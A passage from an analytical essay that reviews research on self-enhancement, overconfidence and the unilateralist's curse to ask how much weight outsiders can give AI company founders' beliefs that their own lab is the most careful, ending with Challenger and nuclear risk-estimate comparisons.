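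About 44 per cent said they followed it more than their peers did, 55 per cent said about as much, and fewer than 1 per cent said less. The overall effect size was 0.74, ranging from 0.60 in the humanities to 0.88 in medicine and the health sciences. Participants also compared their whole field with others. Of these participants, 29 per cent rated their own field higher and about 8 per cent rated it lower, for an effect size of 0.35.

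These answers could all be right, since more than half the participants chose the middle of the scale, but only if Swedish universities employ almost nobody who is less scrupulous than his colleagues. Two-thirds of those invited did not reply, and people with a bad conscience may have been less willing to answer questions about ethics, which would exaggerate the first result. It is harder to see how this could have produced the second result. Like the participants, a founder is judging both himself and a group he belongs to, and so are the employees who tell him how careful the company is.

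In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, Tappin and McKay (2016) tried to measure how much of this self-flattery is unreasonable. They asked Americans and others on an online work platform to rate themselves and the average person on 30 traits, from 1 to 7. On average, participants rated themselves 5.93 for honesty and 6.10 for trustworthiness, and rated the average person 4.44 and 4.30. However, they rated themselves as less sociable than the average person.

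Part of such a gap can be reasonable, since people know less about others and may cautiously rate them nearer the middle of the scale. To allow for this, Tappin and McKay treated each person's self-rating as a clue to what other people are like, which is more reliable the more typical the person is of the group. They calculated how typical each person was, then worked out how highly someone who reasoned well from such clues would have rated himself, given how he rated others. Nearly all of the 270 people in the main analysis had rated their moral qualities higher than that, and the excess was larger for morality than for competence or sociability.

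It is unclear whether people who feel morally superior behave any better. *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy* cites one study in which the feeling was unrelated to how people behaved in trust games, and another in which people behaved better after criticising someone else.

### How people come to favour themselves

Part of the explanation is self-enhancement, the wish to think well of oneself. Zell and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had just received bad news about their intelligence showed a stronger better-than-average effect than people who had received none. In another, researchers showed each participant his own earlier self-rating, presented as the average person's, and participants still rated themselves above it. An AI founder has an unusually strong motive for self-enhancement, because if he is not the careful one, he may be risking other people's lives to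 get rich.

People also know their own intentions but see only what others do. A founder remembers how worried everyone was at the meeting where his company delayed a release, but he sees only the product that a rival released on time. He may therefore judge himself by how much he cared and the rival by what it released. This would happen even if he had no wish to flatter himself, as long as he forgot that his rivals also discuss such worries in private.

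Differences in what people can see also help explain the bias blind spot, the tendency to see biases in others more readily than in oneself. Emily Pronin and colleagues named it in 2002. People who wonder whether they are biased can examine their own thoughts, where they find reasons and good intentions but seldom the bias, because most biases work unnoticed. They can't examine other people's thoughts, so they rely on what they know about human nature. Someone might therefore read about the better-than-average effect, accept that it exists, and recognize it in several colleagues but not in himself.

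Doctors are a good example because the temptation they face is commercial. *Of principles and pens* (Steinman and colleagues, 2001) reports a survey of 105 trainee doctors at a university hospital programme about gifts and marketing from drug companies. Sixty-one per cent said the marketing did not influence what they prescribed, but only 16 per cent thought other doctors were equally unaffected, so at least 45 per cent considered themselves less easily influenced than other doctors. All thirteen who thought it wrong to accept lunches from the companies had accepted them. Yet more than two-thirds of the trainees agreed that hospitals should have rules about dealing with the industry. An AI founder might likewise support regulation because he thinks money will corrupt his competitors.

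Some of the effect has little to do with the self, since people rate even randomly chosen strangers above average, apparently because they judge an individual more favorably than an anonymous group. This explanation works less well for AI founders, who compare themselves with rivals they know by name, some of whom they have worked with. However, Zell and colleagues note that people also rate themselves above specific individuals.

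### Two safest companies

The explanation that best fits the AI companies is that the qualities being rated are vague. In 1989 David Dunning and colleagues found that people favoured themselves more on abstract qualities than on concrete ones, presumably because they could define the abstract ones in a flattering way. For example, one driver may think safe driving means keeping to the speed limit, while another thinks it means having quick reflexes. If each is good at what he has in mind, each can believe he is the safer driver without being wrong about how he drives.

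Suppose that company A spends months testing each model for dangerous capabilities but has mediocre security against theft, while company B has excellent security but tests its models quickly. An impartial judge gives A 9 out of 10 for testing and 5 for security, and gives B 5 for testing and 9 for security. Both companies accept these marks. A thinks testing matters most and gives it 70 per cent of the weight, so it rates its own safety at 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 5, or 7.8, and B's at 6.2. B gives 70 per cent of the weight to security, so it rates itself at 7.8 and A at 6.2.

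Each company can now sincerely call itself the safer one, and a fact-checker would find no false statement in either account. If testing and security are weighted equally, both companies score 7. To settle which is safer, they would have to know how much testing and security each help to prevent a catastrophe, and they can't learn this from past catastrophes because there haven't been any.

A may have put its money into testing because it already believed that testing mattered most, much as people in the lottery experiments picked the box they already favoured. In that case its definition came before its strength in testing, and it would be unfair to assume that A chose the definition out of vanity. But A should then expect that B also invested in what it already thought mattered most. Tappin and McKay point out that if a word is vague enough for one person to be virtuous in his own way,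 it is vague enough for everyone else to be so too. People seem to apply this to themselves and forget that it applies to others.

Vague terms can't fully explain why people rate themselves above others. The Swedish researchers all read the same eight rules just before rating themselves, and they still favoured themselves, though they may have disagreed about which rules mattered most.

### When most people can be right to think they are above average

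In *Apparent Overconfidence* (2011), the economists Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra proved that most people can rank themselves above the median without any of them making a mistake, which psychologists had long assumed was impossible. Benoît and Dubra argue that perfectly rational people could produce such data even if they all understood the question the same way.

Their main example works for any large group, but it is easiest to follow with 300 drivers. Of these, 100 are bad, 100 are middling and 100 are excellent. A bad driver has an 80 per cent chance of an accident in a given year, a middling driver has a 40 per cent chance, and an excellent driver never has one. All of them know these figures, but at first nobody knows which kind of driver he is. After a year, 20 of the bad drivers, 60 of the middling ones and all 100 excellent ones have avoided an accident, which makes 180 in all.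 Each of them can work out his chances:

- excellent: 100/180, or about 56 per cent
- middling: 60/180, or about 33 per cent
- bad: 20/180, or about 11 per cent

Each of the 180 drivers should conclude that he is probably in the top third. So 60 per cent of the 300 drivers rank themselves above average, and all of them are reasoning correctly. The other 120 know that they are not excellent and are probably bad. The drivers' beliefs as a group match reality, because the 180 who each have a 100/180 chance of being excellent include 100 excellent drivers.

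There are limits to what rational people can believe, however. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, state one of them as a simple rule. Suppose that a share x of a group believe they have at least a probability q of being in the top y of it, where q is larger than y. They can all be rational only if

q × x ≤ y

Under the rule, nearly everyone can think himself slightly more likely than not to be in the top half. The fact that 93 per cent of the drivers surveyed by Koppel and colleagues said they were safer than the median therefore proves nothing by itself. But about 71 per cent of the same drivers put themselves in the safest 30 per cent. If they meant that they had at least an even chance of belonging there, the rule allows at most 60 per cent (0.3/0.5). Some of them were probably wrong, unless people who fill in online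 surveys drive unusually well. Benoît and colleagues made a similar calculation for Svenson's American drivers and also found that too many had placed themselves near the top.

Accidents are very common in the example with the 300 drivers, and the result changes if they are rare. Suppose the yearly chance of an accident is 10 per cent for bad drivers, 5 per cent for middling drivers and still zero for excellent ones. After a year, 285 of the 300 have had no accident, but each of them can raise his estimate of being excellent only from 33 per cent to 35 per cent. So 95 per cent of the drivers can reasonably think themselves a little better than average, but none has good grounds for thinking himself much better. An AI company with a clean record is in much the same position, and needs other evidence that it is more careful than its rivals.

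It may have such evidence, for instance from tests outsiders have not seen. Benoît and Dubra point out that two firms can both rationally believe themselves the more skilful when each has favourable evidence about itself that the other lacks. This is the best defence of founders who contradict one another, but it weakens once they have listened to each other, because a rival's confidence suggests that the rival has favourable evidence too. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people who start with the same beliefs and reason perfectly cannot knowingly go on disagreeing about how likely something is. The founders have known one another's opinions for years, so if they still disagree, at least one of Aumann's conditions must be false. They may have started with different beliefs, like companies A and B, or some of them may be overrating themselves.

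To find out whether people really overrate themselves, Benoît and colleagues ran two experiments at Carnegie Mellon University. In the first, 129 people about to take an easy quiz chose whether to bet $10 prizes on their own results or on a draw from a bag of poker chips. When the chips offered an even chance of winning, 74 per cent preferred to bet that they would finish in the top half of the quiz, and 52 per cent that they would finish in the top 30 per cent. The rule allows both figures. But if the people who preferred to bet on finishing in the top 30 per cent had been rational, at least half of them should have finished there, and only a third did.

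In the second experiment, 74 students stated their chance of finishing in the top half. Their answers averaged 67 per cent, whereas a rational group's should average about 50. Students who had got every practice question right gave themselves a 71 per cent chance, and 71 per cent of them succeeded. Those who had missed one or two questions were almost as confident, but only about 40 per cent of them finished in the top half. Some participants may have liked betting on themselves, so the figures may overstate the error.

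Other tests of this kind have given mixed results. Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2010), in *Overconfidence is a Social Signaling Bias*, tested the rational explanation on 1,016 people. Benoît and colleagues count the result as evidence of real overplacement, but also name two tests that found none, one by Moore and Healy. Overplacement is therefore real in some groups, but smaller and less reliable than a figure like 93 per cent suggests.

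### Easy virtues and hard skills

On some tasks the effect reverses. In 1999 Justin Kruger asked 37 students at Cornell University how they compared with their classmates at eight activities. The students placed themselves above average at the easy ones and well below average at most of the hard ones. Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman (2022), in *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty*, repeated the study online and found much the same pattern among 240 people who read the original questions. The table gives the average percentile in which people placed themselves, with 50 as the middle of the group.

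| Activity | Kruger's students | Korbmacher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Using a mouse | 59 | 71 |
| Driving | 65 | 65 |
| Riding a bicycle | 64 | 61 |
| Saving money | 62 | 63 |
| Telling jokes | 47 | 52 |
| Playing chess | 28 | 41 |
| Juggling | 27 | 32 |
| Programming | 25 | 41 |

Korbmacher and colleagues also asked other participants to rate themselves on easier or harder versions of the same activities. People placed themselves at 66 for driving an automatic car in their own country, but at 41 for driving a manual car abroad, on the other side of the road. People want to be good drivers in both situations, so self-enhancement alone can't explain the drop.

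Kruger argued that people think mainly about their own ability and forget that a hard task is hard for everyone. Moore and Healy's point about poor information explains the same pattern without assuming vanity or false modesty. Suppose a student expects scores of about 50 on a quiz. If the quiz is easy and she gets 90, she might raise her guess for the others only to 75, because she hasn't seen their papers, and think she beat them by 15 points. If the quiz is hard and she gets 20, she might guess 35 for the others and think she is well below average.

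The reversal is less certain when money is involved. In 2005 Erik Hoelzl and Aldo Rustichini let people vote on whether a bonus should depend on a vocabulary test or the roll of a die. When the words were difficult and the money was real, most chose the die, as if they expected to do worse than others. Protte (2025), in *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance*, repeated the experiment online with two kinds of lottery, and nearly three-quarters preferred the test. Some said they wanted to control the result or gave moral reasons, so their votes did not depend only on how well they expected to do.

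On Moore and Healy's account, how AI founders compare themselves with their rivals depends largely on whether being careful feels easy, like riding a bicycle, or hard, like juggling. Controlling a machine more intelligent than its makers is surely hard, and nobody has done it. Founders who thought mainly of this task would, on this account, tend to overestimate their own chances but assume that their rivals were doing at least as well. Founders who say "better us than them" seem to assume that their rivals are doing worse.

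Carefulness may feel much easier than control because it seems to take willingness more than talent. Anybody can run another test, delay a launch or listen to a worried colleague. Saving money is similar. In the replication, it was the only activity that people rated as fairly difficult and still thought they were better at than others. Participants asked about saving 20 per cent of their income every month placed themselves at 63, almost the same as those asked about saving 3 per cent. Perhaps people judge their thrift by how hard they try, and a founder may judge his caution in the same way. Daniela Amodei likewise described an effort when she said Anthropic was trying to be as responsible as it could.

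A founder could believe, without contradiction, that his company is more careful than its rivals and that it has little idea how to control a superintelligence. But he would be wrong to worry less about controlling it because he thinks his company is more careful.

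## Who founds a risky company, and what the founder's belief reveals

Almost everyone learns to drive, so a survey of drivers includes modest people as well as vain ones. Founding a company is optional, and people who doubt they could run one well usually do something else. This may be part of why founders think highly of themselves. If so, founders would tend to be overconfident even if people in general underestimated themselves as often as they overestimated themselves.

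### How new owners rate their chances

Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), in *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, surveyed 2,994 Americans who had recently become small-business owners, most by starting or buying a business. The median owner had been in business for 12 months. Owners estimated the odds, out of ten, that their own business would succeed, and then the odds for "any business like yours".

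On average, the owners put their own business's chance of success at 8.1 in 10 and that of similar businesses at 5.9 in 10. A third of the owners said they were certain to succeed, and about a third of those gave a similar business an even chance or worse. Only 5 per cent thought their own odds were worse than those of similar businesses. Earlier studies suggested that fewer than half of all businesses last more than five years under the same owner.

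Benoît and Dubra's defence of confident drivers applies less well to these owners, because an average rating of 8.1 is right only if about 81 per cent of the businesses succeeded. Some of the gap between that figure and measured survival rates may not reflect overconfidence. The weakest businesses may have closed before the survey, and an owner who sells his shop at a profit after three years may call it a success, whereas a survival study would count it as an ending. The owners' much lower ratings of similar businesses are harder to explain, since many of those businesses belonged to people much like themselves.

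The owners' confidence had little to do with how well prepared they were, although better-prepared owners had more reason to be confident. Cooper and colleagues checked nine factors that earlier research had linked to success, such as education, experience, partners and starting capital. Together these explained 1 per cent of the variation in the odds owners gave their own businesses, and 2 per cent of the variation in how far they rated those odds above the odds of similar businesses. Owners who had been trading for 16 months or more were no more optimistic than beginners.

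The owners were serious about their businesses. Half had invested at least $20,000, and the median owner worked 60 hours a week or more. Cooper and colleagues suspected that this commitment had raised the owners' confidence, because people tend to exaggerate the merits of an option once they have chosen it. They also thought that optimism might help an owner work hard and survive setbacks. But an outsider could learn almost nothing from the owners' confidence about how well prepared they were.

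Confidence may also lead people to start businesses. In 2007 Philipp Koellinger, Maria Minniti and Christian Schade compared survey data from many countries and found that people's belief in their own skills was one of the main predictors of whether they started a business. New entrepreneurs were also less likely to stay in business in countries where entrepreneurs were more confident. Countries differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that confidence caused the failures.

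### Competing with other confident people

Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tested whether overconfidence draws people into competition in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999). Their experiment was a game about entering a market, and each round worked as follows:

1. The experimenters announced how many places the market had, for example four.
2. Each player in a group of 12 to 16 decided privately whether to enter, and forecast how many players would enter in total.
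3. The experimenters ranked the entrants, by lot in some rounds and by skill in others. Skill meant the player's score on a quiz or a set of puzzles, which the players took only after making all their decisions.
4. The highest-ranked entrants, up to the number of places, shared $50. Every other entrant lost $10.

With four places and nine entrants, four people share $50 and five lose $10 each, so the entrants as a group break even. If a tenth person enters, the group loses money.

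More people entered when skill decided the ranking. A general taste for gambling doesn't explain the difference, because the same people played both kinds of round and such a taste would have led them to enter equally often in each. Their forecasts of the number of entrants were fairly good, so they had not simply underestimated the competition. Some entered even when their own forecasts implied that the average entrant would lose money, presumably because they expected to do better than average.

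For some sessions, Camerer and Lovallo told people in advance that their earnings would depend partly on their skill at trivia. Volunteers for these sessions entered the skill rounds in much larger numbers, and on average the entrants lost money as a group. Camerer and Lovallo called their mistake reference-group neglect, which means comparing yourself with people in general when your actual competitors are as selected and as confident as you are. A woman who knows more about baseball than nine people in ten should expect to win a quiz against random strangers, but she may have only an even chance of finishing in the top half of a room full of people who came because they know baseball.

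People may also enter for other reasons. Chip Heath and Amos Tversky argued in 1991 that people like uncertain bets on subjects they feel competent in. A later market-entry experiment supported this explanation but also found reference-group neglect. Don Moore and his colleagues found that entry also depends on difficulty, with too many people entering contests on easy tasks and too few entering contests on hard ones. Similarly, Kruger's students thought they were good at using a mouse and bad at juggling.

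The founder of an AI company could correctly believe that he worries more about AI than the typical technology executive does. But several of his competitors also started laboratories because they were worried, so he has much less reason to think he worries more than they do.

### Overrating the option one chooses

Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, showed that people can become overoptimistic without making a reasoning mistake such as reference-group neglect, as long as they start out with different opinions. People who pick the action they think most likely to succeed are more likely to pick one they have overestimated than one they have underestimated.

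For example, three founders could each be choosing among three safety strategies, A, B and C, all of which really have a 50 per cent chance of working. The founders estimate the chances differently:

| | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First founder | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Second founder | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Third founder | 50% | 30% | 70% |

Each founder's estimates average 50 per cent, and so do the three estimates of each strategy, so the founders are not optimistic in general. But the first founder chooses A, the second B and the third C, and each gives his own strategy a 70 per cent chance of success and the other two companies' strategies 50 and 30 per cent. All three conclude that their own company is the safest and overestimate its chance of success by 20 points.

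The error grows with the number of options. If ten strategies are equally good and a founder's errors in judging them follow a bell curve, his favourite will look about one and a half standard deviations better than it is. The same applies to the decision to found a company at all. A worried researcher could also have joined a university, campaigned for regulation or stayed in his old job, and he is most likely to found a company if he overrates what it would achieve.

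In *Skill or Luck?*, Van den Steen used differing opinions to explain why each member of a group might think he is the best, and why people credit their successes to skill and blame their failures on bad luck. A founder who thinks his strategy is excellent will naturally blame a failure on bad luck, because he did not expect the strategy to fail. He may also overestimate his control over the result, even without the cues that Langer studied.

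A founder could correct for this by lowering his estimate of whatever he has chosen. *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* reports four studies in which students and managers seemed unaware that they needed to make this correction and were too optimistic about the options they chose. On this theory, people overestimate an option before they choose it, whereas Cooper and colleagues thought that owners exaggerated their businesses' prospects afterwards. Both could be true of founders. It would help to know which matters more, because a founder who wrote down his estimate before starting the company would avoid the later exaggeration but not the earlier overestimate.

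### When the most optimistic group acts

Van den Steen's founder chooses among several actions. A similar selection happens when several groups consider the same action and any one of them can take it alone. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine a group of scientists who have accidentally made an airborne form of HIV. They all mean well, and most think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but the most optimistic one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, which decides the matter for the whole group.

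In their model, an action has a true value V, which is negative if the action does more harm than good. Each of N groups estimates this value with an independent random error, and acts if its estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the probability that an error is less than x, the chance that a single group wrongly acts is

p = 1 − F(−V)

and the chance that at least one group does so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

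Now suppose the action is founding a company to build a dangerous technology, with a true value of −1 and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. A group will act only if its error is greater than +1, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. With five groups, the chance that none acts is 0.84 to the fifth power, or about 42 per cent, so there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one does. With ten groups, that chance rises to 82 per cent. A group that acts will on average believe the value is about +0.5, an overestimate of 1.5, even though errors across all groups average zero.

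An outsider who asked the founders whether the company was a good idea would therefore hear only from people who had already decided it was. Bostrom and colleagues note a related problem with holding a vote among everyone able to act. Some people may be unable to act only because they decided long ago that the action was wrong and so never acquired the means. A poll of the heads of AI companies would leave out the researchers who considered starting such a company and decided against it.

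Some of the model's assumptions fit the AI companies badly. Many of the founders worked together, read the same arguments and know one another's views, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. If all five groups made exactly the same error, the chance that anyone acted would fall back to 16 per cent, but if one acted, all five would. The model also assumes that the value of the action does not depend on who takes it, while people who argue "better us than them" are claiming that it does. Once one company exists, the next founder faces a different question, because the technology may come whether or not he builds it.

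The physicist Joseph Rotblat reasoned in a similar way during the Second World War. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium atoms could lead to an extraordinarily powerful explosion, and at first resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues, and this started Britain's atomic bomb project. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he later left the Manhattan Project after coming to think he had overestimated the German threat. Rotblat feared the bomb from the start, but he overrated the danger of leaving it to someone else. This error can make a founder act even if he sees the technology clearly.

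Groups that understood the curse could avoid most of the harm by demanding better evidence before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much better, assuming that true values and errors both follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1. With two groups, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if its estimate is above 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues on similar grounds that the curse does not afflict all agents who can act alone. But few people are likely to raise their threshold if the students and managers in *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* are typical.

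*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not show independent action to be mostly harmful, an objection Bostrom and colleagues had raised themselves. Dissidents and inventors have done much good against the wishes of their contemporaries, and Daniel Ellsberg would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had needed a vote of the officials who could read them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse only offset their excessive caution. This second reply is hard to apply to AI founders, because investors have competed to fund them in recent years.

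### What an outsider learns from the belief

Founders may be overconfident for all these reasons and still be more careful than other people. A founder's opinion of his own care would then be some evidence of how careful he is, though weak. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely people's opinions of themselves correlate with the truth.

Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, averaged 22 meta-analyses that compared people's ratings of their own abilities with tests, grades or other people's assessments. The average correlation was 0.29, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It was highest, at 0.63, for competence in a language, where speakers soon find out whether others understand them. It was lowest, at 0.09, for skills such as reading people's expressions, where feedback is rare.

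Nobody knows the corresponding figure for carefulness. Zell and Krizan left out personality traits, and carefulness is partly a trait and partly an ability. They found lower correlations for complex tasks than for simple ones (0.20 against 0.32) and for broad self-ratings than for specific ones (0.18 against 0.28). A founder's belief that his company is careful is a broad judgement about a complex task, and he gets almost no feedback about the catastrophes that matter most. This suggests a figure below 0.29, though it could be higher if people know their own character better than their abilities.

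With 0.29 as a stand-in, let true care and self-rated care both follow a bell curve. Without other information, there is an even chance that a given person is above the median in true care. If he rates himself in the top 44 per cent (the share of the Swedish researchers who said they followed good practice more than their peers did), the chance rises to about 60 per cent. For a founder whose self-rating is two standard deviations above average, higher than about 98 per cent of people's, the calculation is

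P(above the median) = Φ(0.29 × 2 / √(1 − 0.29²)) ≈ 0.73

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. So the most confident founders probably are more careful than the median person. But the best guess is that such a founder is only 0.58 standard deviations above average, and there is about a 27 per cent chance that he is below the median.

The results depend heavily on the correlation:

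| Correlation between self-rating and truth | Chance of being above the median, if self-rating is in the top 44% | Chance of being above the median, if self-rating is two standard deviations up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 (nonverbal skills) | 53% | 57% |
| 0.20 (highly complex tasks) | 57% | 66% |
| 0.29 (average for abilities) | 60% | 73% |
| 0.63 (language competence) | 74% | 95% |

A correlation cannot show whether people overrate themselves in general. If everyone overstated their carefulness by the same amount, the correlation would stay the same, and an outsider could subtract the excess. People's belief in their own carefulness is weak evidence because some exaggerate much more than others, and an outsider cannot tell who they are.

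A founder's belief in his own carefulness is even less useful for choosing between founders. If two founders rate themselves equally highly, each is equally likely to be the more careful. If one founder's self-rating is a standard deviation higher than the other's, he still has only about a 58 per cent chance of being the more careful.

Selection weakens the evidence further. Suppose that only people who rate their own care at least one standard deviation above average ever found a risky company. Their self-ratings would average about 1.5 standard deviations above the population mean, but their true care would average only about 0.44 above it. They would be more careful than most people, but by much less than they believe. Because they all rate themselves highly, the correlation between self-rating and true care within this group would fall from 0.29 to about 0.13. Differences in confidence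 among founders would then be very weak evidence of differences in care. A founder's belief that they are "above the median" would mean little too, since their rivals are also founders.

Outsiders also have to infer the belief from what founders say, and founders have good commercial reasons to say they are careful whether or not they believe it. If 95 per cent of careful founders and 90 per cent of careless ones would say that they take safety seriously, hearing a founder say it raises the probability that he is careful from 50 per cent to only 51 per cent (0.95/1.85).

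### Reasons to believe the founder anyway

None of this shows that any particular founder is wrong. A nervous passenger may believe his plane will land safely because he can't bear to think about a crash, and he is almost certainly right. The origin of a belief affects how much an outsider should learn from someone's holding it. To find out whether a founder's belief is true, the outsider has to look at the company, just as the passenger would look at accident statistics.

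A founder may also know things that outsiders do not. Anthropic's founders had seen OpenAI from the inside, and any founder knows which warnings he has acted on and which tests his models have failed. A belief based on such facts deserves more weight than one based on a general feeling of being responsible. But the facts are better evidence than the belief, and a founder can often publish them. When he can't, perhaps because they would help someone steal a model or build a weapon, he can show them to an outsider who will keep them secret. The small-business owners also had private information, and their confidence was still almost unrelated to their preparation, as far as Cooper and colleagues could measure it.

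Critics of the companies also have biases and interests. By Van den Steen's reasoning, a campaigner who chose campaigning from several options has probably overrated what it will achieve. His income or standing may depend on the belief that the founders are reckless, and he can see their biases more easily than his own. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse also works in reverse. If any one of several groups can block a project, the most pessimistic group decides, and good projects fail too often.

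This is a fair reply to a critic who expects others to accept his judgement merely because he is sure of it, but it does not make the founder's confidence any more informative or settle who should bear the risk while the two sides disagree. If a critic blocks a safe technology, people may lose medicines or wealth, which can be a terrible loss, but they may be able to try again later, whereas nobody can correct the mistake if a founder's technology kills everyone.

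### Acts that a careless founder would avoid

If careful and careless founders say the same things, an outsider needs to find something they would do differently. Economists call such an act a costly signal. It shows a disposition because someone without that disposition would find the act too burdensome. Michael Spence gave the best-known account in 1973, using education as his example. If studying is harder for less able people, an employer can learn something about an applicant's ability from his degree, even if the course taught him nothing useful.

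The act must cost a careless founder more than it costs a careful one, and the reward for being thought careful must lie between the two costs:

cost to a careful founder < reward < cost to a careless founder

Suppose a reputation for care is worth $100 million to an AI company because it attracts staff, customers and friendly regulators. Delaying a new model for extra testing would lose any company $150 million in sales. A careful founder values the reduction in danger at $80 million, so his net loss from the delay is only $70 million, and he will delay to earn the reputation. A careless founder will not, because he would bear the full $150 million loss. A press release about safety costs almost nothing, so both founders will issue one.

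The size of the reward matters as much as the cost. If the reputation were worth $200 million, the careless founder would delay as well, and outsiders could no longer tell the two founders apart. If it were worth only $50 million, neither would delay to earn it. An outsider therefore has to ask what a company stood to gain from an expensive act. A delay that wins a large government contract is weaker evidence of care than one that wins nothing.

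Real signals are never this clear, because careful founders sometimes can't delay and careless ones sometimes delay for other reasons, such as a shortage of chips. But an imperfect signal can be much better evidence than a founder's statement. Suppose 40 per cent of careful founders and 10 per cent of careless ones would delay a profitable release. If a founder has a 50 per cent chance of being careful, seeing him delay raises that chance to 80 per cent. Seeing him not delay is weaker evidence that he is careless, and lowers the chance that he is careful to 40 per cent. Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude could be such a signal, if outsiders can rule out other reasons for it.

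Some sacrifices show a founder's confidence rather than his care. The small-business owners put their savings and evenings into their businesses, which showed that they sincerely expected to succeed, but not that they were well prepared. Similarly, a founder who gives up a safe, well-paid job to start an AI company shows that he believes in the company, but a careless founder with the same confidence would give up the job just as readily.

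A sincere founder who overrates his own care is harder to detect. He values safety, so he may be as willing to accept a delay as a founder who really is careful. The delay shows that he means well, and it may also make the model safer if his staff use the time for useful tests, but it doesn't show that he knows which tests are useful. An inspection can reveal more about him than a delay can. He may welcome inspectors because he expects to pass, so the invitation proves little, but they can check whether the tests would catch a dangerous model and whether anyone acted on the results. They might also find that a rival who talks less about safety runs a more careful company.

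## Safety beliefs and accident records in other hazardous technologies

AI has not yet caused the kind of catastrophe its builders fear, so nobody can check their confidence against one. Older technologies have had accidents, and in several cases investigators or researchers recorded how safe the builders had thought the technology was. Some of these builders were badly wrong, but other people who handle equally dangerous machines have been right to be confident.

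### The Shuttle's odds

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. A rubber O-ring had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a launch at roughly 1 in 100, while managers at NASA put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, he pointed out, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

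The shuttles flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and NASA lost two, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003. At the managers' odds, the chance of losing two or more in 135 flights is less than one in a million. At the engineers' odds, it is about 39 per cent. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, Bryan O'Connor, a later director of shuttle operations, remembered NASA's estimate before Challenger as 1 in 10,000. Even at those odds, the chance of losing two or more is only about 1 in 11,000.

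The engineers also seem to have been too optimistic. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used what NASA had learned in 30 years of flying to estimate the danger of its earlier flights. It put the risk on the first flight at 1 in 12, according to *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014). *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011) quotes a newspaper account of what appears to be the same research, which gives the risk as 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, the last of which was Challenger's fatal flight. At those odds, NASA had only about a 7 per cent chance of completing its first 24 flights without a loss. NASA may have been lucky for five years, or the later estimate may be too high. Either way, the engineers had probably underestimated the danger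 several times over.

Estimates of the chance of a main engine failure differed by employer too. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, put it at 1 in 10,000. NASA's own engineers at the Marshall centre said 1 in 300, their managers said 1 in 100,000, and an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. The engines never destroyed a shuttle, so the consultant may have been too pessimistic, but 135 flights are too few to confirm Rocketdyne's estimate.

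Feynman could not tell whether the managers believed their figure. They might have exaggerated to keep government money coming, or been sincere and hardly ever talked to their engineers about risk. An outsider has the same difficulty telling whether an AI founder is sincere.

### What experts leave out

In 1976 Hynes and Vanmarcke tested experts who, unlike NASA's managers, had no budget to defend. They asked seven internationally known soil engineers to predict how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it gave way, and to give a range that they thought had a 50 per cent chance of containing the true height. If the engineers had judged their own uncertainty correctly, three or four of the seven ranges should have contained the true height, but none did (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, *Facts vs. Fears*, 1980).

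This looks like overprecision, since seven independent experts with well-judged ranges would all miss only once in 128 tries. But all seven were predicting the behaviour of the same clay, so one shared mistake could have misled them all, and the experiment is weaker evidence than that figure suggests. The result still fits a broader pattern. When researchers ask people for ranges they are 98 per cent sure contain the answer, the answer falls outside 20 to 50 per cent of the time. The geotechnical engineer Christian, reviewing his own field, writes that groups of experts tend to estimate averages well but give ranges that are too narrow.

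People forget about causes of failure that they aren't shown. Slovic and colleagues showed professional mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average, a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. Some of the mechanics saw a version with three branches missing, including the ignition system. They should have assigned about 44 per cent of failures to the category "all other problems" to account for the missing causes, but they assigned it 22 per cent.

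Safety analysts face the same problem with machines that haven't been in use for long. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that just before Challenger's last flight, the real risk was about five times what a detailed analysis would have predicted at the time, mostly because of the two weaknesses that later destroyed Challenger and Columbia. They estimate that the total risk was at first about ten times the known risk for the early Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which engineers developed in a great hurry, and about three times for the American Atlas. They found almost no gap for the Delta rocket, whose designers had started from an older rocket, the Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable.

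In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study, the first full analysis of its kind, predicted one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation. By 2014 the world's commercial nuclear reactors had run for a combined total of about 15,000 years and had three such accidents, four times the predicted rate. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the study covered only American reactors and two of the three accidents happened elsewhere.

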